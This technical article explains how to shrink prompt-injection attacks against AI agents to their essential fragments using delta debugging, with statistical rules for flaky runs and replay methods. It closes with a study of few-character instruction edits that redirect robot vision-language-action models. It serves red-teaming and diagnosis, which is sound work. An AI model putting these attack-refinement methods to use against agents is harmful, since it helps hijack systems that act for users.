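- No test helps until the blocks are single fragments, which costs up to 4*n* tests.
- From then on, only the last complement fails each time, so ddmin goes through all the others to remove one fragment. This adds *n*² − *n* tests.

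For 100 fragments, that means between about 13 and 10,300 tests. If an agent run takes one minute, the best case finishes in about a quarter of an hour and the worst in just over a week. Zeller considers the worst case unlikely in practice, but the end of a reduction can still be very slow. In one of his experiments, on a crash of the lexical analyser generator FLEX, ddmin cut a million random characters to 2,122 in 494 tests, then needed more than 10,000 further tests to remove one more character. It therefore makes sense to limit the number of agent runs and accept the shortest failing input found by then, though some of its fragments may be unnecessary for the failure.

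### Why 1-minimal need not mean smallest

If ddmin runs to the end, its result is 1-minimal, meaning the agent fails on it but stops failing when the tester removes any single fragment. This is because ddmin stops only after it has tried removing each remaining fragment on its own.

A tester might have to run every combination of fragments to be sure of finding the smallest failing input. Eight fragments have 254 combinations, excluding the full set and the empty one, and 40 fragments have about a trillion. ddmin avoids running them all because it tries removing some fragments only separately, without checking whether the agent would still fail if two or more of them were removed together.

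Suppose that F4 in the supplier email opens a quotation and F5 closes it, and that the agent ignores the planted text if only one of them is present. ddmin reaches F3–F6 as before, but now it can't remove either F4 or F5 alone without making the attack fail. It therefore returns all four fragments, which is a 1-minimal result, although F3 and F6 would have been enough.

ddmin missed the shorter input because its blocks separated F4 from F5. If F7 and F8 had been the quotation marks, ddmin would have removed them together as a block. One-at-a-time deletion would have kept both. Large deletions can therefore give a smaller result as well as a faster one, depending on where the block boundaries fall.

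A short result takes few tests to check further. In the four-fragment example, ddmin has already tested two of the six possible pairs, and testing the other four would find F3 and F6. With ten fragments remaining, removing each pair in turn takes 45 tests, which is worthwhile if the tester plans to spend hours diagnosing the result.

An email can also contain two independent attacks. Suppose the agent fails whenever the email contains F3 and F6, and also whenever it contains F5, F7 and F8. ddmin's second test keeps only F5–F8. The agent still fails, so ddmin discards the first half and ends with F5, F7 and F8, missing the smaller attack. The web page in Zeller's Mozilla study contained several tags that could each crash the browser, and ddmin returned one of them. He suggests repairing the fault and then running the original input again, since a failure that persists has another cause. A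 tester who doesn't want to wait for a repair can delete one fragment of the result from the original email and minimize again. The agent still fails on the supplier email without F5, and ddmin then finds F3 and F6.

### Choosing the fragments

The algorithm works with any kind of fragment, and researchers have used several kinds on text that language models read. *SkillReducer* (2026) shortens the descriptions that an agent uses to choose between skills. It treats clauses as fragments and keeps a deletion if the agent still chooses correctly. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) applies ddmin to few-shot prompts, which teach a model a task through worked examples. *DDOR* (2026) starts from harmless prompts that a model wrongly refuses and isolates a minimal part that triggers the refusal, which is a five-word phrase in its running example. The approach is older than current language models.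 *Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization* (2020) used delta debugging to shrink inputs to neural models while preserving the model's prediction, just as delta debugging preserves a crash when it shrinks inputs to ordinary programs.

Zeller worked from coarse fragments to fine ones. He first reduced the Mozilla page by lines, which took 57 tests, and then reduced the one remaining line by characters to a bare eight-character tag. An email can be reduced the same way, by deleting sentences first and then words. If an email has 40 sentences of 20 words each and two sentences remain after the first stage, the second stage has only 40 words to consider instead of 800.

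Starting with sentences also keeps the text readable for as long as possible. Deleting a word can make a sentence ungrammatical or reverse its meaning. If the agent then behaves correctly, the tester can't tell whether the attack depended on that word or the deletion made the sentence unintelligible. The agent may also fail on the damaged text for a new reason, which is a form of slippage, and unlike a compiler, it won't report that its input was invalid. Clauses are small enough for most diagnoses, and deleting words is useful mainly when the tester suspects that particular wording matters.

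Deleting whole sentences can cause damage too, by making the remaining ones unclear. If F6 uses "it" for something named in F2, ddmin will keep F2 even if F2 contributes nothing else to the attack. The tester can replace such pronouns with the nouns they stand for before starting, as long as the agent still fails on the edited email.

### Keeping the structure intact

Agents read many inputs that a program has to parse first, such as web pages or structured tool results. Deleting a closing bracket may make the whole input unreadable. The Fuzzing Book demonstrates this with the expression 1 + (2 * 3) and a test that fails on any valid expression containing brackets. ddmin tries 20 deletions, all of which produce invalid expressions, so it returns the original unchanged. A reducer that uses the grammar can replace one part of the expression with a smaller part of the same type and reach (3).

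ddmin can still make progress when some deletions happen to be valid. Zeller reduced a C program that crashed the GCC compiler from 755 characters to 77, using no knowledge of the language. The first two tests removed three quarters of the program, and the rest of the reduction took 731 tests, many of them on code that wasn't valid C.

Misherghi and Su's hierarchical delta debugging (HDD) avoids many invalid deletions by using the input's structure. *Validity-Preserving Delta Debugging via Generator Trace Reduction* (2024) explains that HDD applies ddmin to the parse tree, where each node is a unit such as a statement or a tag with its contents. Deleting a node deletes everything inside it, so an opening tag is deleted along with its closing tag. For an email thread, the levels could be messages, paragraphs, sentences and words.

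Paragraph structure can save tests even in plain prose. Suppose F1–F4 form one paragraph of the supplier email and F5–F8 another. Two tests show that the failure requires both paragraphs. The tester then runs ddmin on the first paragraph while leaving the second in place. Only F3 matters there, so ddmin acts as a binary search and takes three tests. The second paragraph takes three more. Two final tests confirm the result, for a total of ten, compared with 16 for ordinary ddmin. The gain depends on each paragraph having only one necessary sentence.

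HDD requires a grammar, and planted text often mixes formats or breaks their rules. *AutoDiDact* (Kumbhakern and Gopinath, 2026) infers the structure from the oracle instead. It first looks for a neutral word, such as a space, that it can insert between units but not inside them. For example, if a C program crashes a compiler by calling a function named trace, adding a space before the opening bracket preserves the crash, while adding one in the middle of the name prevents it. Inserting an unrelated character at the same place must also prevent the crash, which shows that the compiler isn't ignoring that part of the program. The places that accept a space divide the program into tokens.

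The tool then looks for delimiters, which are pairs of tokens that must stay together. For example, it adds a second pair of brackets around an expression, then separately tries adding only the opening bracket and only the closing one. If the crash still occurs with the full pair but not with either bracket alone, the brackets are linked at that place. The tool accepts a pair once it has found two such places. It can then delete the brackets with their contents or delete only the brackets. Finally, it shortens each name, changing every occurrence at once.

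On a 49-byte fragment of the crashing program, Kumbhakern and Gopinath measured the value of each kind of knowledge:

| What the reducer can use | Tests | Final size |
|---|---|---|
| Bytes only | 111 | 36 bytes |
| Tokens | 58 | 34 bytes |
| Tokens and delimiters | 47 | 25 bytes |
| The same, then shortening names everywhere | 62 | 17 bytes |

Of the 111 tests in the first row, 103 were on programs that didn't compile. But these counts assume the reducer already has the structure. Finding the space alone took 289 tests on this example, far more than the reduction.

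The overhead of inference matters less for large inputs. AutoDiDact found a neutral word in 75 of 125 inputs, including all 74 text inputs. On those 75, it produced results 83 percent smaller than byte-level delta debugging did, using 37 percent fewer tests. For inputs of at least 10 KiB, its results were 98 percent smaller and took 87 percent fewer tests. Below 1 KiB, they were 30 percent smaller but took 1.79 times as many tests. On one large C program, the byte-level method stopped at 45,061 bytes after 232,803 tests, while AutoDiDact reached 151 bytes after 3,023. HDD, which had a grammar, produced results of about the same size with roughly a quarter of AutoDiDact's tests.

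All of these were inputs to conventional programs. A short planted email is in the size range where AutoDiDact needs extra tests, and using nearly 300 agent runs to find the spaces would be wasteful when the tester can already see the sentences. Inference also may not work on prose, because an agent usually tolerates a stray character in the middle of a word. If the failure survives the unrelated character everywhere, AutoDiDact stops searching for a neutral word. The idea of testing for linked parts still applies to prompts. In the quotation example, a tester who notices that F4 and F5 look like a pair can try deleting them together in one test.

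### Monotonicity and skipped tests

A minimizer can save runs by predicting some results. These predictions usually rely on monotonicity, the assumption that a failing input still fails when material is added to it. Equivalently, if the agent behaves correctly on a set of fragments, it also behaves correctly on every subset of them.

The supplier email is monotone, since every set containing F3 and F6 makes the agent fail. Once F1–F4 has passed, its subsets F1–F2, F3–F4, F3 and F4 don't need testing. Skipping every subset of a set that has passed would remove eight of ddmin's 16 tests without changing the result.

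Under monotonicity, a 1-minimal input contains no smaller failing input. Every smaller subset lies within one of the sets that ddmin tested by removing a single fragment, and all of those passed. The quotation example violates monotonicity because {F3, F6} makes the agent fail, but adding F4 without F5 stops the failure.

Attacks on language models probably violate monotonicity often. Added text can make an agent more likely to refuse, and TriageFuzz's results suggested that a few words account for most of a model's tendency to refuse. Suppose F4 contains such a word and the agent behaves correctly on {F3, F4, F6}. A minimizer that assumes monotonicity will then skip the subset {F3, F6}, where the agent fails. ddmin's guarantee of 1-minimality doesn't depend on monotonicity, but the guarantee no longer holds if the minimizer skips tests that would have failed.

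Tao and Xue (2025), in *Accelerating Delta Debugging through Probabilistic Monotonicity Assessment*, make the skipping depend on how monotone the input has been so far. Their method, PMA, keeps a running count *M* that starts at zero. Each time a new failing input turns up, PMA checks whether any larger input containing it has passed. If none has, the result fits monotonicity and *M* goes up by one. If one has, *M* goes down by one. The confidence in monotonicity is

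*C*(*M*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*M*))

which is 0.50 at the start, 0.73 when *M* is 1, 0.88 when it is 2 and 0.95 when it is 3. Before each test, PMA checks whether a larger input containing this one has already passed. If so, it skips the test with probability *C*(*M*). It always runs the other tests.

On the supplier email, PMA would have a 50 percent chance of skipping each of the four two-fragment blocks. Two successful reductions would raise that chance to 88 percent by the time ddmin reached single fragments. If a skipped test counts as a pass from then on, PMA would skip five or six of the 16 tests on average.

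Tao and Xue trace a similar example, a program of eight statements of which two matter, and report that PMA skips 16 of 28 tests. But 11 of the skipped tests repeat earlier ones, so a cache would also have avoided them. The 28 tests include 16 distinct ones, and the prediction itself avoids five of those.

They also ran PMA on 30 C programs, comparing it with Chisel, a reducer that uses ddmin and learns which tests to try first. PMA ran 80.5 percent fewer tests on average and took 59.2 percent less time. Its final programs were 6.7 percent smaller on average, mainly because both tools hit a three-hour limit on six programs and PMA had usually removed more code by then. On 19 programs the final sizes were identical, and on three, PMA's were slightly larger.

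In one of those three, PMA skipped four tests on which the compiler would have failed, and one of these tests would have removed another 174 tokens. In three of the four cases, a larger program had compiled correctly and removing an if statement exposed the bug, which is a true violation of monotonicity. In the fourth, the larger program hadn't compiled because of a missing label, and PMA had counted that as a pass. This is a practical reason to keep unresolved agent runs out of the predictions.

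ProbDD estimates the probability that each part of the input will remain in the final result, and uses these estimates to choose what to delete next. *Toward a Better Understanding of Probabilistic Delta Debugging* (2024) found that ddmin and ProbDD made nearly the same number of successful deletions on a set of C programs (12,158 and 11,696), but ddmin ran many more tests that removed nothing. Two categories of test, including repeat tests of parts it had already tried, made up a large portion of ddmin's work but produced only 231 of its successful deletions.

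In Tao and Xue's comparison, PMA was 22 percent faster than ProbDD even though it ran 13 percent more tests on average, because ProbDD spends more time on calculation between tests. That difference matters when a test is a quick compilation. An agent run takes far longer than the calculation, so ProbDD's smaller number of tests would probably make it the better choice for agents. These studies did not measure either method on prompts, and both methods can miss deletions that ordinary ddmin would find. A tester can recover the guarantee of 1-minimality by finishing with one-at-a-time deletion and skipping nothing.

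### Deleting text or asking a model to rewrite it

A tester could instead give the whole failing input to a language model and ask for a shorter version. Yang, Ren and colleagues (2025) compared this with ddmin in *Input Reduction Enhanced LLM-based Program Repair*, using test inputs for programs rather than prompts. They collected 200 incorrect C++ solutions to 20 programming-contest tasks, along with an input that exposed the error in each solution. The median input was larger than a megabyte.

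Their system, ReduceFix, gives the model a task description and an example of a working reducer, and the model writes a Python script that runs ddmin on inputs for that task. The script keeps a deletion if the incorrect program and a correct one still give different answers, and it has 60 seconds to finish. For comparison, the researchers had the same model shorten each failing input directly, in a single attempt. A reduction counted as successful if the result was shorter and still exposed the error.

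| | Model shortens the input | Model writes a ddmin script |
|---|---|---|
| Success on all 200 programs | 40% | 95% |
| Success on the 80 of middle difficulty | 16% | 96% |
| Input tokens | 5,687,356 | 94,217 |
| Output tokens | 1,268 | 20,270 |
| Cost | $0.632 | $0.017 |

When the scripts succeeded, they removed 89.1 percent of the input on average. They were also cheaper because the model wrote one script per task and never read the huge inputs.

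The 40 percent figure is weak evidence of how well a model would shorten a one-page email, which is hundreds of times smaller. The model also got only one attempt and couldn't see whether its version still worked, while a script could test as many deletions as fit into a minute. A model would compete better if it proposed several rewrites, with a test after each.

In one of ReduceFix's failures, a generated script deleted part of the input and then renumbered the rest. The error depended on the original large numbers, so it disappeared after the renumbering, and the script rejected every reduction and returned the full input. The researchers fixed this by testing again after the renumbering and restoring the original numbers if the error had disappeared. Testing deletions and rewrites separately likewise keeps a good deletion in a prompt from being rejected because of a bad rewrite.

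For natural language, rewriting can repair the grammar after a deletion or merge two long sentences into a short one, which ddmin can't do. But a model that reads an injection to shorten it may refuse or follow the planted instructions. A model can write a ddmin script without seeing the attack, and an email split into sentences hardly needs a custom script.

A rewrite also adds words that weren't in the original email. If the agent fails on the new version, those words may be part of the reason, and the tester can no longer trace the failure to particular fragments of the original. It is therefore better to finish the deletions and save the result before rewriting. The rewritten version should serve only as a more readable copy, and only after the tester has checked that the agent still fails on it in the same way.

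## Shrinking when the same prompt fails only sometimes

ddmin relies on a single run to decide whether the agent fails on an input, but language models often give different answers to the same prompt. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, 20 times each, varying the random seed and the temperature, which controls how random the output is. Depending on the model, the verdict (refusal, partial answer or full answer) changed at least once for 18 to 28 percent of the requests. Even at temperature 0, which removes deliberate randomness, it changed for 5 to 12 percent. Some of that was noise in the judge model. These were single replies to plain requests, and an agent that makes many model calls in each run probably varies more.

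### Two kinds of wrong verdict

Each shortened input that ddmin tests is a candidate. If the agent happens to behave correctly on a candidate that usually makes it fail, ddmin keeps text it could have deleted. This is often temporary, because ddmin may get another chance to delete the same text in smaller blocks.

The opposite error is worse. If the agent happens to fail on a candidate that is missing text the attack needs, ddmin deletes that text permanently. Every later candidate is part of this weakened input and rarely makes the agent fail, so ddmin stops with useless fragments still in place.

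Suppose the agent now fails on the supplier email in 90 percent of runs when F3 and F6 are both present, and in 5 percent otherwise. The ddmin trace for this email had 16 tests, four on candidates with both fragments and 12 on candidates missing at least one. With one run per test, the agent fails all four of the first group with probability 0.9⁴, or 0.66, and passes all 12 of the second with probability 0.95¹², or 0.54. All 16 results are therefore correct only about 35 percent of the time.

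Clapp, Bastani and colleagues (2016), in *Minimizing GUI Event Traces*, measured this damage on Android apps. They started with sequences of 500 random taps that reached a particular screen, the equivalent of the agent's failure, and deleted taps while the app still reached it. Their algorithm ran each candidate up to 20 times. When they tried to shorten 28 of its results further with only one run per candidate, eight became shorter. On average, those eight went from 8.75 taps to 6.25, and the number of runs that reached the screen fell from 17.25 out of 20 to 9.38. One sequence lost a single tap and went from 18 successes to one, although two others still succeeded 18 times.

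### The K-of-N rule

Zhu, Mansur and colleagues (2026), in *Delta Debugging for LLM-integrated Systems*, adapted Clapp and colleagues' algorithm at Amazon Web Services to find which parts of a prompt led to a wrong answer. They run each candidate *N* times and accept it only if it fails more than *K* times. Requiring at least four failures in five runs therefore means *N* = 5 and *K* = 3. If the candidate's true failure rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of accepting it is

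*P*(accept) = Σ C(*N*, *i*) × *p*^*i* × (1 − *p*)^(*N* − *i*), summed over *i* from *K* + 1 to *N*

where C(*N*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* runs out of *N*. For four of five, this is 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵. The table gives the chance of acceptance under several rules, including the 18 of 20 that Clapp and colleagues used.

| Candidate's true failure rate | One run | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 18 of 20 |
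|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | >0.99 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.04 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.19 | <0.01 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | <0.01 | <0.01 | <0.01 |

The four-of-five rule accepts a candidate that fails 90 percent of the time only slightly more often than a single run does. Its advantage is that it rejects weak candidates. In the supplier email, it accepts all four true reductions with probability 0.92⁴, or about 0.71, and almost never accepts any of the 12 incomplete candidates. This raises the chance of a correct trace from 35 to 71 percent.

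The chance of a correct final result is even higher, about 91 percent, because ddmin can recover from most missed reductions. If it wrongly rejects F3–F8, for example, it goes on to test F1–F6 and can remove F1 and F2 later. But if it wrongly rejects {F3, F6} at the last step, it stops with F5 still in the email.

More runs don't help if the threshold is too high. If a reduction must fail in at least 18 of 20 runs to be accepted, the chance of accepting all four reductions is only 21 percent, because the candidates' failure rate of 90 percent is exactly at the threshold. Requiring at least three failures in five runs raises that chance to 97 percent, but also accepts half of the candidates that fail 50 percent of the time. It makes sense to measure the full email's failure rate first and set the threshold well below it.

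The formula also assumes that one run can't affect the next. If the agent's mailbox still contains a message forwarded in an earlier run, the runs are no longer independent. Clapp and colleagues cleared each app's stored data between replays.

Even with a strict rule, errors occur over a long reduction. Clapp and colleagues calculated that a candidate that passed their 18-of-20 test had a better than 95 percent chance of a true success rate of at least 0.85. After 20 such decisions, the simplest lower bound on the chance that all were right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. They therefore ran every final result another 20 times. Most held up, but some of the longer sequences succeeded in only 11 or 12 of those runs. The runs that led ddmin to accept an input can't replace this check, because they have the same selection bias as a search's winning runs.

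### Stopping once the verdict is settled

Running each of 16 tests five times takes 80 agent runs. Many of these are unnecessary if the rule requires at least four failures in five runs, because a candidate can be rejected after two correct runs or accepted after four failures.

If the agent never fails on the 12 incomplete candidates, each needs only two runs, for a total of 24. The four good candidates need about 4.3 runs each, or 17 in all. Early stopping reduces the total from 80 runs to about 41 without changing any verdict. A three-of-five rule would take about 49 runs, because rejecting a candidate would require three correct runs.

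Stopping early saves more runs when the rule is stricter. If a candidate must succeed in 18 of 20 runs, three unsuccessful runs are enough to reject it, so one that never succeeds takes three runs instead of 20.

Clapp and colleagues ran 15 emulators in parallel, so they also had to decide which candidates to run next. Their heuristic first tries every candidate a few times, then prioritizes those that have succeeded at least 80 percent of the time, since one accepted candidate ends the round. They compared this with a mathematically optimal schedule, which took 83 hours to compute for five candidates. On popular commercial apps, the average reduction took 24.6 hours with the heuristic and 23.8 with the optimal schedule, and the overall difference was not statistically significant. A tester with several sandboxes can reasonably use the heuristic.

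### Which failure rate to preserve

One app in the Android study shows a dialog on about half of its first launches. A single tap reaches the login screen when the dialog is absent, but a different sequence is needed when it appears. The algorithm found a three-tap sequence that works in both cases and succeeded in all 20 check runs. Single-run reduction cut it to two taps, which succeeded in only six of 20, so whether the third tap is necessary depends on how reliable the result has to be.

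The same question arises with prompts. Suppose F3 and F6 together make the agent fail in 60 percent of runs, adding F5 raises this to 90 percent, and F3 alone produces a failure in 5 percent. The tester has to choose what the minimizer should preserve:

| What to preserve | Result | When it is useful |
|---|---|---|
| Any failure at all | Possibly F3 alone | Finding out what can ever trigger the failure |
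| A failure rate of at least 50 percent | {F3, F6} | Diagnosis and repeatable tests |
| The original failure rate | {F3, F5, F6} | Explaining why the full email works so often |

If the tester keeps any candidate that fails at least once, the result depends on the number of runs. With 20 runs, a candidate that fails 5 percent of the time has a 64 percent chance of failing at least once. Requiring a minimum failure rate is usually more practical. A prompt that fails 60 percent of the time has a 97 percent chance of failing at least once in four runs, so it is still convenient for testing a repair.

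The acceptance rule has to match the minimum failure rate the tester wants to keep. A rule that requires four failures in five runs accepts a candidate with a 60 percent failure rate about a third of the time, so two reductions of the same email could easily end with different fragments. A tester who wants to keep any candidate that fails more than 50 percent of the time needs a lower threshold and more runs.

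No fixed number of runs can guarantee that a result is exactly minimal. Clapp and colleagues found two sequences for the same screen, one with five taps and one with four. After replaying each 300 more times, they estimated success rates of about 0.89 and 0.84, a difference that 20 runs would rarely reveal. As a candidate's success rate approaches the threshold, the number of runs needed to tell whether it is above or below grows without limit. Clapp and colleagues therefore call a result approximately 1-minimal if its rate is no more than a small tolerance below the threshold and deleting any single element takes the rate below the threshold itself.

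### Stochastic delta debugging for elevators and robots

Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026), in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, tried to preserve both the original failure rate and the type of failure. They worked with simulations of two programs that control machinery. One assigns elevators to passengers with a randomized algorithm, and each of its six test inputs describes a full day of traffic with 3,105 to 6,558 passengers. The other drives a small robot around three circuits, and its path varies between runs because of timing and simulator noise.

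Their baseline method works as follows:

1. Run the original input repeatedly, group similar failures into clusters and choose the largest cluster as the target.
2. Delete everything that comes after the target failure.
3. Remove the first half of the remaining input, run the candidate 30 times and count the failures that belong to the target cluster.
4. Compare these runs with those of the original. Fisher's exact test compares how often the failure occurs, and the Mann-Whitney U test compares the characteristics of the failures.
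5. If the candidate fails about as often as the original, or more often, and in a similar way, keep it and remove more. Otherwise, put part of the deleted text or events back.

The clustering helps prevent slippage, in which the shrunken prompt triggers a different failure from the original. For the mail agent, a tester could group failures by the tool the agent called and the recipient it chose, then count only those that match the original attack.

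Two failure rates can differ a lot without the difference being statistically significant. If the original email fails in 27 of 30 runs and a candidate fails in 20 of 30, Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.057, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Valle and colleagues also limit the odds ratio to 1.68, which would require the candidate to fail in at least 26 runs. Their comparison of failure characteristics has no such limit, so it could miss slippage when there are few failures to compare.

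A full elevator simulation takes about four to six minutes, so 30 runs of a full-length input take two to three hours. A second version of the method therefore runs a candidate once at first, accepts it provisionally if the failure looks like the original one, and continues from there. If the failure doesn't appear, the method runs the candidate 30 times and, if necessary, goes back through the earlier inputs until one passes the full comparison. The final result also has to pass this comparison.

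Valle and colleagues repeated each reduction ten times. The speculative version had a lower median running time in all nine scenarios, but the difference was statistically significant in only three. It also removed more of the input, and that difference was significant in five scenarios. A third version, which starts from moments when every elevator is stationary, produced a significantly smaller result in one elevator scenario but took about 43 minutes longer in another.

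Speculation would probably save fewer runs with ddmin than with Valle and colleagues' method, which only searches for a later starting point and so keeps one continuous stretch of the original. ddmin also tests many isolated pieces, and most of them don't make the agent fail. In the supplier email, 12 of the 16 tests would trigger the full set of 30 runs. The K-of-N rule with early stopping would reject each of those 12 candidates after two or three runs.

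### Whether shorter inputs fail more reliably

Valle and colleagues found that in all six elevator scenarios, the minimized inputs reproduced the failure more often than the originals. In three of them, the reproduction rate reached 100 percent with both the baseline and the speculative version. On the robot, the speculative version's median rate was 100 percent for two circuits and above 80 percent for the third.

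They suggest that removing irrelevant stretches of a long simulation makes the failure more consistent because random variation has fewer chances to change the course of events. That is plausible, but their acceptance rule also contributes, because it rejects candidates that fail less often than the original and keeps those that fail more often.

The explanation applies only partly to agents. Deleting a sentence from an email may not shorten the run, because the agent still lists the messages, reads the email and calls the forwarding tool. Deleting whole messages or tool results is closer to what Valle and colleagues did. Removing a sentence can still raise the failure rate if that sentence was making the agent refuse.

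Minimization can also lower the failure rate gradually. Suppose four fragments each add five percentage points to an email's 90 percent failure rate. The effect of removing any one of them is too small to detect in five runs, but removing all four lowers the rate to 70 percent. Comparing each candidate with the original email, instead of with the previous candidate, makes this drift easier to notice.

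Studies of prompt length suggest that shortening a prompt could make one model more likely to refuse and another less likely. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave agents harmful tasks and added up to 200,000 tokens of irrelevant material. With random tokens placed after the task, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5 to 40 percent. Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80 to 10 percent according to the abstract, although the results section describes a drop of only half. These results may not carry over to shrinking an email, because the padding was far longer than an email, the harmful tasks came from the user, and the agents also became worse at harmless tasks.

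In an exploratory analysis, Larsen found that prompts with several sentences had slightly less stable verdicts than single-sentence ones (a correlation of −0.21). The analysis compared different requests, so it doesn't show that deleting sentences from a prompt would make its verdict more stable.

Neither study measured an attack before and after minimization. A tester can do this with an equal number of fresh runs of the original and minimized emails. If the agent fails in 45 of 50 runs with the original and 35 of 50 with the minimized version, the drop is unlikely to be due to chance (p is about 0.02), and the minimizer has probably removed something that made the attack more reliable.

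### What a practical prompt reducer offers

*promptmin*, a command-line tool that applies ddmin to prompts, has a K-of-N mode and a strict mode for unstable results. Its documentation gives three of five as the example for K-of-N mode and three runs as the example for strict mode. If strict mode requires all three runs to fail, then at a failure rate of 0.9 it would accept all four true reductions in the supplier email only 28 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for three of five.

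The tool can also retest the final prompt and limit the total number of runs. If the failure doesn't recur in the final test, or the tool reaches the limit, it labels the result as best-effort instead of reporting success. Its introductory example allows 60 runs. For the supplier email, that is too few for 16 tests of five runs each, but enough for a four-of-five rule with early stopping.

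## Shrinking attacks that unfold over many steps

So far the minimizer has deleted sentences from one planted email. By the time an agent acts on that email, it has also read other messages, a list of tools and perhaps an earlier conversation with the user, and the attack may depend on any of them. ddmin can also treat each of these as a fragment.

| What the tester removes | What the deletion can show | Complication |
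|---|---|---|
| Earlier messages in the conversation | Whether the attack needed groundwork in an earlier turn | The agent's later replies may refer to the deleted message |
| Tool results, such as other emails | Whether the attack relies on other material | Without them, the agent may make different calls |
| Available tools | Which tools the attack uses | Removing the tool that does the damage always stops the failure |
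| Skill files | Whether packaged instructions contribute | The agent may need them for the user's task |
| Steps the agent took | Which actions the damage required | The agent chooses its own steps, so the tester can delete them only from a recording |

Deleting something near the start of a run can change everything after it. If the tester deletes an old email, for example, the agent may open the remaining messages in a different order and never reach the planted one. The tester therefore has to decide how much of the original run to reuse when trying a deletion.

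### Replaying a run or starting it again

A new run of an agent rarely follows the same steps as the original. *Chronicle* (2026) gives two reasons besides the model's randomness: tools read outside data that may have changed, and retries alter how many times a step runs. It argues that developers need to be able to change one component of a recorded run while keeping everything else fixed.

But keeping everything else fixed can make the minimizer remove text that the attack needs. Suppose F3 in the supplier email gets the agent to look up an outside contact, and F6 gets it to forward a message to that contact. The tester deletes F3 from the recorded email, leaves the recorded lookup in the context and asks the model for its next call. The model still has the contact's address and F6, so it forwards the message. The minimizer then discards F3, although the test showed only that F3 is unnecessary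 once the lookup has happened. In a fresh run without F3, the agent never looks up the contact and behaves correctly.

*AgentCheck* (2026) avoids this error by running the model afresh and recording only the tools' responses. It answers the agent's calls from a cache, changes one response and reports where the new run first diverges from the original. If F3 were deleted, the agent would skip the lookup, and the tester would see that F3 matters. However, the cache has no response for a call the agent didn't make in the original run.

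*Repair or Resample?* (2026) replays recorded results up to a chosen point and runs everything live from there. Before returning each result, it checks that the system's call matches the recorded one, and it stops the replay if they differ. This suits minimization because deleting a sentence can't affect anything the agent did before reading it. If a run takes 20 model calls and the agent reads the supplier email just before call 12, each test needs nine live calls instead of 20. Minimizing that email took about 41 runs under a four-of-five rule with early stopping, so replay would reduce the total from about 820 model calls to about 369. Replay saves nothing when the tester removes a tool description, because the description is in the context from the first call.

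The failure rate from such a test applies only to runs that begin the same way. This is one reason some of MetaPI's attacks worked after replayed steps but failed in full runs.

*VERSE* (2026) instead reruns a coding agent's recorded commands and file edits, so every tool result is new, and then lets the agent continue on its own. This helps when removing one step changes a file that later steps read. *VERSE* also reports that reading a trace identifies the kind of failure far more reliably than the step where it occurred, so finding the step requires execution.

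| Method | What runs afresh | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the recorded context | The next model call | Would the model still make this call after the same history? |
| Answer tool calls from a cache | Every model call | Would the agent still fail if the tools returned the same data? |
| Replay up to the change | Everything after the change | Does the change matter after this particular opening? |
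| Re-execute recorded actions | The tools, then the agent | Do these actions still lead to the failure? |
| Start again | Everything | Does the agent fail on this input? |

An attacker can't make the agent repeat a recorded run, so only fresh runs measure the actual risk. The methods that need less compute can still help choose which deletions to try, as long as the tester confirms the final result with several fresh runs.

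### Robots that follow a misspelled instruction

The fullest published example of searching for a multi-step attack and then minimizing it comes from robotics. In *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues (2026) attacked models that turn a written instruction and a camera image into robot movements. The robot makes a few movements, takes a new image and runs the model again with the same instruction, so one altered instruction can influence every later decision.

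In the main example, the user tells the robot to put a bowl on the stove, and the attacker wants the robot to put it on a plate instead. The attacker can change only the instruction, by at most 12 character edits. The altered text must stay readable and must not mention the plate or tell the robot to ignore anything. It must also still count as the original command under three checks: a rule-based parser, a comparison with the robot's list of known commands, and a judge model.

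The search runs for at most eight rounds, each generating up to 512 variants with edits such as swapped letters, repeated letters and stray punctuation. It ranks the variants on images recorded in earlier runs, comparing the robot's movements under each variant with its movements under the original instruction and under an explicit request for the attacker's goal. It then runs up to 16 variants in the simulator. Images from some of these runs, including failed ones, are added to the set used for ranking, so the next round covers situations that the attacks create.

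Once a variant works, the minimizer tries to undo whole altered stretches of text and then individual character edits, taking the largest first. After each attempt, it checks the text rules again and reruns the robot. It keeps the reversal only if the bowl still ends up on the plate and not on the stove. According to the written description, this continues until no remaining edit can be undone on its own, which would make the set of edits 1-minimal. The pseudocode shows only one pass, which wouldn't guarantee that. Puthumanaillam and colleagues don't claim to find the shortest possible attack.

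The attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time on seven of the nine architectures.

| Model | Attack success rate | Character edits in successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97.5% | 2.6 |
| GR00T-N1 | 96.8% | 2.5 |
| π0-FAST | 95.6% | 2.4 |
| SmolVLA | 94.7% | 3.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 93.9% | 3.8 |
| MolmoAct | 93.4% | 3.1 |
| OpenVLA | 91.8% | 3.7 |
| Octo | 88.6% | 4.2 |
| VLA-0 | 82.8% | 5.4 |

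These rates cover only cases where the robot could do both the original task and the attacker's task when asked directly. OpenVLA could do the attacker's task in 69.4 percent of cases, so its rate across all cases would be much lower.

The edit counts describe the prompts after minimization. The paper calls them medians, but a median of whole numbers can't be 3.7. They match the averages of the mean edit counts for the four groups of tasks. The paper gives no lengths from before minimization, so we can't tell how much the minimizer removed. It may have removed little, because the search already penalizes long edits and can't exceed 12 characters.

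It is also uncertain how reliably the minimal prompts would work in repeated runs. In simulation, each test was a single run from a fixed starting position, with a fixed random seed for the four models that sample their movements. An edit needed from that position might not be needed from another. The tests on a physical robot arm were more demanding, with 15 trials per condition and objects shifted by up to about 3 centimeters. Puthumanaillam and colleagues searched for and minimized those attacks on the arm itself, and report that performance on the original task collapsed.

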